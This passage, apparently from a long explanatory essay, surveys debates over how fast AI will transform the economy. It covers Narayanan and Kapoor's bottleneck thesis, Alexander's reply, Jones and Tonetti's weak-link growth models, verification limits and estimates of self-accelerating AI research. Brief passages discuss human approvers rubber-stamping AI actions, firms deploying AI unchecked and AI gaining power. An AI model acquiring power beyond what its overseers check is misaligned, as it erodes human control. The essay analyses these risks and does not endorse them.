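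Products also need reliability. In his machine-learning conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that models from three leading companies had become far more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. A model with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a law firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, and someone would have to check all its work. None of the AI agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

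At the third stage, people can have access to a tool without using it much. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use made up at most 3.5% of working hours.

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, examine what happens once lawyers and clients have good tools. They begin with rules against practising law without a licence. More than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose by default because they never respond, though many of the suits have no merit. New York provides a tick-box form for responding, but one of its questions is about "laches", a defence based on the claimant's delay. When the non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form, it had to go to court to establish that this was legal. It won, but lost the protection on appeal. An AI system could explain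 laches to every defendant in the state, but the company supplying it might be breaking the law.

The second obstacle is that lawyers compete with one another. Suppose that one side does an amount a of useful legal work, the other side does b, and the first side's chance of winning is

P = a / (a + b).

If AI lets only the first side do ten times as much work, that side's chances improve. If both sides do ten times as much, the tens cancel and P stays the same. Real cases also depend on the facts and the law, but the formula shows how lawyers could become much more productive without their clients gaining anything. Curl and colleagues think something like this happened when documents became digital. Searching became easier, but there was far more to search, and lawyers could overwhelm their opponents with documents. Among Fortune 200 companies, the average annual cost of large lawsuits rose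 from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though Curl and colleagues admit there is too little evidence to say how much of the increase was caused by digitisation.

The third obstacle is how fast judges read and clients decide. If AI produces many more filings, judges can take longer, which delays justice, or delegate more to assistants, which lowers its quality.

Only some of this is delay that would pass with time. The licensing rule is a removable bottleneck, which a legislature could abolish in a single session. Clients gain nothing from the arms race even after every lawyer has adopted AI. It comes close to a hard ceiling on AI's usefulness for beating an opponent with the same tools, although courts could cut costs by limiting how much each side may file. Human judges also impose a ceiling for as long as society insists on having them. Narayanan and Kapoor's best-documented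 example therefore contains all three versions of the claim that context limits usefulness: delay, removable bottlenecks and ceilings.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate. They separate capability from *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. In the hospital, a brilliant scheduler that can only suggest a rota has less power than a mediocre one that can issue it. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can prevent a capable system from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

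They also argue that AI is one of the tools that make people more powerful, so AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than people using it. Chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks reward fast calculation so heavily.

This part of the argument is less secure than the four stages. A human partner might stop contributing because the system is faster, but could also stop because it has better judgement. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also acknowledges that people who must approve every action tend to approve without checking, or their firm loses to a less careful rival. Firms would then be under pressure to give AI power as well as work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to restrain them, because poorly controlled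 AI makes too many errors to be good business, but that restraint weakens as errors become rarer.

### Why self-improvement would not remove the bottlenecks

If AI systems design better AI systems, the first of the four stages speeds up. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would not produce superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the systems and "cannot be overcome by improving their technical design". Narayanan's example is medicine, where trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. If a drug took 3 years to design and 12 to test, a machine that designed it in an afternoon would cut the total from 15 years to 12.

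Narayanan regards recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. He agrees with people who say that artificial general intelligence has arrived, if they mean that today's models could eventually transform the economy. In his view, they would do so over a couple of decades as firms and regulators removed the obstacles, even if the models never improved again. The delay would then come entirely from adoption, because the models would become more useful without becoming more capable.

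He also points out that "self-improvement" could mean almost anything from a program that tries small changes and keeps the good ones, which researchers have had for years, to a replacement for the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He expects near-term systems to improve what a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and to do less well at creative work. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an August 2026 essay that draws on two case studies, among their most important. What a computer can check includes some of the hardest intellectual work, as the AI system that solved a Millennium Prize problem shows.

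The conclusion about superintelligence follows only if the bottlenecks are outside the system and the system can't affect them. Unreliability is one of the barriers that Narayanan says the laboratories will not solve, yet it is at least partly a property of the models, and he hopes reliability will keep improving. The essay's example of self-driving cars has a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads. But teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so how much road experience a driver needs depends heavily on the learner. Medical trials are a better example, because the time it takes to see how a patient fares doesn't depend on the learner.

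### Alexander's reply

The comparison with teenage drivers comes from Scott Alexander, a blogger and doctor who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In that scenario, published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply he wrote with colleagues, he argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users of AI, but the most aggressive users will set the pace.

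They disagree about hospitals, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. They take this as a reason to expect slow adoption wherever errors are dangerous. Alexander replies that doctors started using AI without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Hospitals still had no good sepsis predictor, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and no hospital had to buy anything or train anyone. He thinks AI spreads easily because it is so general and so like a person that a lawyer can consult it much as he would a paralegal.

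Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures combine very different uses. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also noted that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. These numbers are from 2024 and 2025 and are a poor guide to use now. But 76% and 12% are too far apart to describe the same behaviour, so either side can cite a headline rate of "use" as support.

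Alexander makes a stronger argument about whose adoption matters. His scenario depends on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis. Laboratories face little regulation and know their own models better than anyone. Anthropic's rapid shift to AI-written code supports his argument.

Narayanan argues that writing code was never the main constraint on software. He divides an engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering software the engineer is accountable for, and he estimates that writing is perhaps a third of the work. By the formula for partial speedups in the previous section, writing the code instantly would make the whole job only 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 times as fast. That may explain why the large amount of AI-written code has not produced an equally large increase in output.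 But the calculation assumes that AI never learns to do the other two-thirds.

The two sides also disagree about whether gradual change is reassuring. The essay expects automation in AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees, but says that an exponential curve is continuous too. He compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

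Other critics accept the economics but object to what Narayanan and Kapoor infer about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed that AI's effects on jobs had so far been those of an ordinary general-purpose technology, but thought its risks in hacking and biology abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how much society invests in its defences, and had never depended on slow adoption. They conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". So even if they are right about the economy, slow adoption gives little protection against someone who wants to do harm.

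Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that AI's social effects are unpredictable, and say the same was true of cars and social media.

### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they themselves call it a very weak claim. In its simplest form, it holds that a long causal chain connects AI's capabilities to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. It is hard to imagine an observation that would refute this, because even if AI transformed the economy in three years, it would still have done so through a fast causal chain.

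The prediction that the transformation will take decades could turn out to be wrong. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the *AI 2027* authors in a statement published in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for its development.

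But this test would settle the question only very late. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and they don't think a laboratory could build it without long experience of the real world. By the time a system met their definition, it would be doing the work of the best people, and much of the transformation would be over. The time between stages would be an earlier sign. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric power. If law firms or accountants reorganised around AI in five years, the prediction of decades would be wrong in those industries, with or without AGI.

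AI has already advanced faster than parts of the joint statement predicted. All five authors thought AI might match experts by 2027 or 2028 on most existing benchmarks, possibly including the third version of Chollet's ARC test, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was well on the way. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the solution of a Millennium Prize problem. Salvaggio reports that METR found an acceleration at Anthropic, but it concerns benchmark scores and so doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. These developments all belong to the first stage, and the delay Narayanan and Kapoor predict comes later. The five authors also expected mundane failures to persist, and none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

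Narayanan and Kapoor have been less consistent about self-improvement. They write in their guide that the thesis holds even if AI learns to improve itself, but concede in a footnote that it "might be wrong", and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. By July 2026 Narayanan was telling his audience that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, and gave self-improvement as the example. The concession makes sense only if a much better system might find ways around some of the important bottlenecks, which is what Alexander has argued all along.

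### Forecasting and persuasion

The original essay also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools. Both predictions are about a hard limit on AI's capabilities, and the argument about adoption could hold even if both are wrong.

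Their reasoning is that some error is irreducible because the world is partly random, and that trained people are already close to the limit. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, makes this precise. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

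p(1 − p) + (f − p)²,

and lower scores are better. For an election that one candidate has a 70% chance of winning, the first term is 0.21, and no forecaster can expect to do better than that. Somebody who says 80% adds only 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that the second term is already small for the best human teams.

Alexander grants that there is a limit to how good forecasting can get but sees no reason why it should be at the human level. Anyone who had named the limit in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting systematically, and he identified "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways of combining predictions that beat individual forecasters.

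Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such improvements support their view, because they came from better methods and tools rather than better brains. They added that the limit moves as data improve, and that advances in AI can help both sides of the comparison. This reply defends the prediction but makes it harder to test. If the human team may consult the best available model, it can copy the model's forecasts, so AI can never win by much. The prediction can be meaningfully tested only if the team's tools stay simple, as the original wording suggests.

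Neither prediction can be judged right or wrong in late 2026, largely because their authors gave no threshold for "meaningfully" and admitted that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasters or limited patience in persuaders. Narayanan still held the idea behind the predictions in July 2026, when he compared a surprising number of tasks to predicting the weather a year ahead, which chaos theory rules out, and said that people are already pretty much at the limits. But chaos theory doesn't establish how close human forecasters are to the limit for elections.

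Persuasion is harder to test. The essay criticises a study that measured how well AI could talk people into donating a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity without any persuasion. In a fair test, the AI would have to try to persuade people to do themselves real harm, which no ethics committee is likely to approve. Fraud might supply better evidence, if investigators could compare the success rates of scams run by AI and by people.

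## Economic models of what unlimited software would be worth

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that faster invention leaves the later stages as slow as before, but they don't estimate how much the economy would gain if software did its share of the work instantly and for free. Several economists have, and their estimates range from about 2% of output to unlimited growth. Most of the difference comes from how much of total spending goes to the tasks that AI takes over, and how well doing more of those tasks can make up for a shortage of others.

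### Design and construction

Suppose a firm needs design and construction to produce houses. Free plans won't let a fixed number of building crews put up many more houses, but better plans do help a little, because crews waste less time and material. Let D be the amount of design and C the amount of construction, and suppose that the number of houses is

Y = 1 / (1/D + 1/C).

With 10 units each of design and construction, the firm builds five houses. If AI raises design to 100 units, the firm builds 9.1, and with unlimited design it builds 10. It can't build more than 10 without more construction, which has become the weak link.

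The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how severe this limit is. If the price of design falls 1% relative to construction, the firm uses about σ% more design per unit of construction. In the example, σ is 1/2. If σ is 0, every house needs fixed amounts of both, and extra plans are useless. If σ is 1 or more, enough design can make up for almost any shortage of construction, so unlimited design would mean unlimited houses.

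The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extend this to a whole economy with many tasks:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1.

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ is its importance. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks as more of the task gets done, and falls to zero when the amount is infinite. The scarce tasks then determine total output. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of this kind in 1993, partly inspired by the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s and inverts a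 matrix almost instantly, but somebody must still decide which matrix to invert.

### The gain from infinite productivity

To find what unlimited software would be worth, divide all tasks into two groups, those that AI will do in unlimited quantity (A) and the rest (B). Write r for (1−σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1. The production function becomes

Y^(−r) = α_A A^(−r) + α_B B^(−r).

In a competitive economy, each task earns what one more unit of it would add to output. It follows that a group's cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it, equals its fraction of the sum on the right. If the A tasks have a cost share of s, the B term therefore makes up the remaining 1 − s of the sum. When A becomes infinite, its term vanishes and only the B term is left:

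Y_new^(−r) = (1 − s) Y^(−r).

Rearranging gives Jones and Tonetti's result:

Y_new / Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 1/2 the exponent is 1, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). This is *Amdahl's law* from computer science, the rule for partial speedups that Thorstad applies to self-improving AI. The match is also exact for finite improvements: if the A tasks become k times more plentiful, output rises by a factor of 1/((1−s) + s/k). Here s is the A tasks' share of costs, whereas in Amdahl's law it is the share of a program's running time that is sped up.

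The table gives output as a multiple of its present level after AI makes different sets of tasks infinitely productive.

| Tasks | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but a twentieth of tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Infinite free software would make the country about 2% richer at σ = 1/2, and less than 1% richer at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Their second case covers all the work that a remote worker with a computer could do, which they value at half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive raises output by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3.

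In an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones again found that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist. But this time he took cognitive labour to be half of all inputs, not a third. With a share of one half, the formula gives 19% only if σ is about 0.2, so two different pairs of assumptions happen to produce the same figure. If σ were 1/2, GDP would double.

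In the table's last row, people still do only a twentieth of the work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that the remaining tasks might include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity at everything else makes the economy less than four times as rich. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As other things become cheap, a growing share of spending goes to work that doesn't get cheaper.

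### What the calculation holds fixed

The calculation is far too generous in assuming that software has infinite productivity, but it underestimates software's value in other ways. It holds the B tasks at their present level, which implies that the people who used to do cognitive work do nothing afterwards, when some of them would presumably become nurses or electricians.

Jones and Tonetti don't rework their example with these people in new jobs, but it is easy to do. Suppose that cognitive labour, other labour and capital each receive a third of spending, and that everyone earns the same wage, so half of all workers are in cognitive jobs. If they all retrain and become as good at the other jobs as the people already doing them, the labour available for those jobs doubles while the stock of capital stays the same. At σ = 1/2,

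Y_new / Y = 1 / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3) = 2.

With perfect retraining, output doubles instead of rising by half. At σ = 0.3, it rises by 48% instead of 19%. If investors then also doubled the capital stock, output at σ = 0.3 would reach 2.4 times its original level. Perfect retraining is unrealistic, so these figures are upper limits for the example, but they show that much of the apparent weakness of unlimited software comes from leaving half the workforce idle.

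The calculation also measures everything software could ever do by today's cost share of 2%, which is roughly what the software industry now contributes to GDP. A program that did all cognitive work would also be software, and its share would be a third rather than 2%. As with the hospital scheduler, the limit depends on how broadly one defines the software's job.

Jones and Tonetti's model also leaves out new products. It has a fixed list of tasks that people have always done in some form. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model, these are successively better ways of doing the same task. Jones and Tonetti tried adding new kinds of goods, which complicated the model but left many of its predictions the same. However, GDP may be a poor measure of the value of some new products. Conversable Economist suggests that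 if AI-assisted research gave people decades more of healthy life, this could matter more to them than the effect on economic growth.

### The evidence on substitution

Nobody has measured σ directly for all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. They cite a review of such studies that supports an average of 0.3, and newer research that finds values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these numbers as upper limits on σ because firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

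Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, instead set σ at 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. They note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Charles Jones worked on both papers, so his choice has varied within a year. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, derive the elasticity between labour and AI from the costs of training and running models, rather than choosing a value. Training is a fixed cost, so AI has a greater advantage over people in tasks that firms perform on a large scale. If they are right, the elasticity can change as AI becomes cheaper, and past estimates may not apply in the future.

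Jones and Tonetti's evidence includes the share of income that goes to computers. In the American private business sector, it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If tasks could easily replace one another, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on computers as they became much cheaper. The falling share suggests that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1.

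But the share did not fall nearly as far as it would have if σ were 0.3 and computers had a fixed list of tasks. Under those assumptions, one doubling of computing relative to everything else would have cut the share from 4.3% to about 0.9%, and computing power doubled many times. Either people kept finding new work for computers, which is how Jones and Tonetti explain growth in general, or σ is much closer to 1 than they assume. Either way, 2% is too low as a long-run estimate of what unlimited software would be worth.

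### When machines keep taking over tasks

In Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2019 model, as Jones and Tonetti describe it, machines take over more and more tasks but don't get better at the ones they already do. The remaining tasks can hold growth back, but growth can become explosive if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and new ideas.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve, and firms switch from people to machines whenever machines become cheaper. Workers can move between tasks, so the objection about idle workers doesn't apply. The model has a feedback loop in which automation raises output, part of the extra output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks.

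They run the model at two speeds. Jones presented the newer results at Stanford in May 2026. If machines continue to improve as they have in American private business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only about 2.6% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is then about 15% higher than it would be with constant growth.

If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the simulated economy reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, and the result means only that nothing in the model remains to slow growth. The dates are not forecasts, because the simulation begins with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the actual American rate.

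The long-run outcome depends on whether machines eventually take over every task. Jones and Tonetti try three possibilities. If machines can do everything, growth explodes even at the historical pace of improvement, though a summary of their February talk in Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, puts infinite income about two centuries away. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth speeds up for decades and then falls towards half a per cent a year, which is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Between these cases, the share of work left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The outcome then depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which they call Φ. Below 1, growth settles at

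Φ × n / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. Above 1, growth explodes. They estimate Φ at 0.95 for private business, which implies that growth will eventually reach 19% a year, and at about 2 for the computer industry.

A value so close to 1 makes the distant future almost impossible to predict. Growth would settle at 9% a year if Φ were 0.90 and explode if it were 1.01. The historical estimates behind Φ are also weak. Jones and Tonetti had no records of how many tasks machines took over in each decade, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for an estimate, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half that estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Machines' annual lead also changed between drafts, from five points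 or more in the February abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), to three in the March version.

These problems affect the slow start less than the distant future. At the historical pace, the three possibilities produce almost identical growth for the next 75 years, so even after decades of watching the economy, we couldn't tell whether it was heading for an explosion or a permanent slowdown. That means we also can't tell from past growth whether any task will always need people. Jones and Tonetti chose the 3% to illustrate a possibility and don't claim to have found such tasks.

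Their work therefore supports the view that the bottleneck can be removed. The infinite-software formula puts a ceiling on output that no further gain in the A tasks can raise, but the ceiling rises every time a task moves from B to A. It is permanent only if some essential tasks always need people and σ is below 1. Chollet's "hard limit" requires both conditions, and when these models produce such a limit, they do so by assuming both.

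### Candidates for a permanent weak link

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) restates the economist Pascual Restrepo's formal definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of the task also grows without limit, or one more unit of it becomes worth an unlimited amount. Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence can do any human task if it has enough computing power, so no human task permanently limits output in his model. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, wages settle at the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

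Bara questions that assumption for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines do well at mathematics but badly at many things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times more computing to automate than cognitive work, and total computing power grows by about 22% a year. AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. If computing power doubled every year, physical work would take about 27 years. Even a ten-million-fold difference in computing requirements therefore only delays the automation of physical work, as long as computing power keeps growing exponentially.

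Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing can automate. Workers who do them keep a fixed share of income forever, but output still grows without limit because he uses a production function with σ = 1, in which unlimited cognitive work compensates for scarce physical work. The existence of tasks that can't be automated is therefore not enough on its own to cap output.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the weak link limiting growth will be people's capacity to check what AI systems have done. The cost of having AI do a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but checking the result takes human time and experience. As a result, the gap between what AI can do and what people can check widens. They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were the first AI products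 to spread, since a user can judge the output in seconds.

AI could also reduce the supply of people able to check it. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work. If a law firm gives that work to AI, in ten years it will have fewer experienced lawyers to review what the AI produces. According to Catalini and colleagues, using one AI to check another may create false confidence, because the two can share the same blind spots.

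This is a plausible bottleneck, but its size varies greatly between tasks. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without using any expert's time, but nobody can quickly verify a twenty-year investment plan. Catalini and colleagues want firms and governments to expand verification with better monitoring tools and shared reference data, which makes sense only if the bottleneck can be at least partly removed. They also warn that competition will push firms to deploy AI without checking it. A shortage of verification would then reduce the value of the output without slowing adoption or measured output, so GDP figures could rise without any increase in usefulness.

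### Replies from people who expect faster growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts that Jones and Tonetti have produced a reasonable account of past automation but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. In their model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once. Coey expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks, because automating those will be most profitable. The weak-link model supports this expectation, since all spending goes to the B tasks when the A tasks become infinitely plentiful, and anyone who could automate a B task would earn a great deal. Decades of work on household robots suggest that a large reward doesn't guarantee success, but a model that leaves out the reward's effect on research is likely to make automation too slow.

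He also suggests adding a stock of digital workers, which would grow through investment in AI and could work alongside people and machines. This could offset the slow growth of the human workforce, the main constraint on growth in the model, but that would depend on what the digital workers could do. A million more of them would relieve a shortage of programmers but not of electricians, unless they had robots to control.

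He also objects to the idea that each task is done either by people or by machines. AI may help a nurse look after more patients without replacing her. The human tasks at the end of the list would then become more productive too, and the half a per cent a year that Jones and Tonetti allow for human improvement would be too low. They chose that figure by what they call introspection, to fit the weak improvement they found in their historical data.

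Coey's most damaging point is that AI may change numbers that Jones and Tonetti treat as constants. One of these, φ, describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. Jones and Tonetti set it at −2, so discoveries become steadily harder to make. Coey thinks AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If φ rose to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 in the historical case, and growth would eventually explode. Coey offers only anecdotes that AI is having this effect, but the calculation shows that a small change would be enough. Jones and Tonetti's model also has no separate stock of ideas about AI, so it can't represent AI systems that improve AI faster than they improve everything else.

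Firms may also be able to work around a weak link. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can perform several in a row. A firm might let AI do a step that a person would do slightly better, because handing the work to a person and back costs more than the lost quality. A small improvement in AI can then produce a sudden jump in productivity by joining two short runs of automated steps into a long one.

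The investor Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts the weak-link model but thinks its weak links will disappear much sooner. He expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's cases. He points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. AI systems have since completed longer and longer tasks on METR's tests, and he believes the trend will extend to physical work.

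Most of his argument depends on that last step, which is also the least certain. METR's tests consist of work on a computer. A robot also needs hands, batteries and a factory to build it, and McCluskey says that hardware engineering is now the main constraint on robots. He also claims that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. But he expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and how much it limited growth would still depend on how easily other inputs could replace it. He and Jones and Tonetti all expect bottlenecks of some kind, but they disagree about how long people will remain the bottleneck.

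### Estimates for the next few years

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the following decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, AI would have made the economy at most 1% more productive by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% more productive by Aghion and Bunel's.

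Acemoglu used a rule known as Hulten's theorem, which gives the gain in productivity as the sum of the cost savings on each task, weighted by the task's share of spending. Korinek and colleagues illustrate the rule with an economy in which labour receives 60% of income. AI can help with 30% of the work, firms use it for 40% of that, and it cuts costs there by 0.45 in logarithmic terms, or a little over a third. The gain is

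0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

or about 3%. If the last three numbers were each half as large, the gain would be only 0.4%. Moderate disagreements about what AI can do, who uses it and how much it saves can therefore multiply into a gap like the one between Acemoglu and his critics.

σ doesn't appear in this rule at all. Weak links have little effect while the savings are small and start to matter as the automated tasks become very cheap. The dispute about the next decade is mostly about capability and adoption, so nobody should read Acemoglu's low figure as evidence of a hard ceiling.

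Korinek and colleagues, whose paper the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, go beyond this approximation by modeling how workers who lose cognitive jobs search for jobs elsewhere and how firms gradually acquire more capital. They set out three scenarios, without saying how likely each is, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, even with σ at 1/2 and no advances in robotics. Growth can therefore be fast despite weak links if AI takes over a large share of work within a few years and displaced workers can move to the tasks that remain.

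Most people who study the question expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expects annual growth of 2.5%. Even if AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expect growth of only about 4%. For them to be right, AI must spread much more slowly than in the extreme scenario, or the remaining weak links must limit growth considerably more.

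## Limits on AI that speeds up AI research

AI research could accelerate enormously while the economy grew at the 2.5% a year that most forecasters expect. In economic models, growth is limited by jobs such as nursing and electrical work, but an AI company needs little of either to improve its AI. It needs chips, electricity, data, experiments and a few thousand skilled staff, and it already controls most of these. Limits on the wider economy need not slow it down, so a fast takeoff depends more on AI research than on any other use of AI. AI research is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that bottlenecks outside AI systems would prevent superintelligence.

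AI could enlarge the research staff very quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a researcher's day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and running that many would leave no computing power for customers. The estimate also assumes that AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than today's models. But even the low end of the range, two million researchers, is hundreds of times as many as any AI company employs.

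### The condition for acceleration

Extra researchers produce a lasting acceleration only if their work outpaces the growing difficulty of the problems. Chan and colleagues write A for the quality of AI software, such as the amount of work it gets from a given number of chips. Once AI does all the research, the effective workforce grows in proportion to A, and

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c × A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r is below 1, each improvement makes the next one slower to arrive.

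Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though the uncertainty range extends below 1 in two of them. Using averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, they find that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

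The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas most models cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast. A lower r would matter much more, and Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect one. The estimates come from years when companies were also buying far more chips, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware.

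### Research that only people can do

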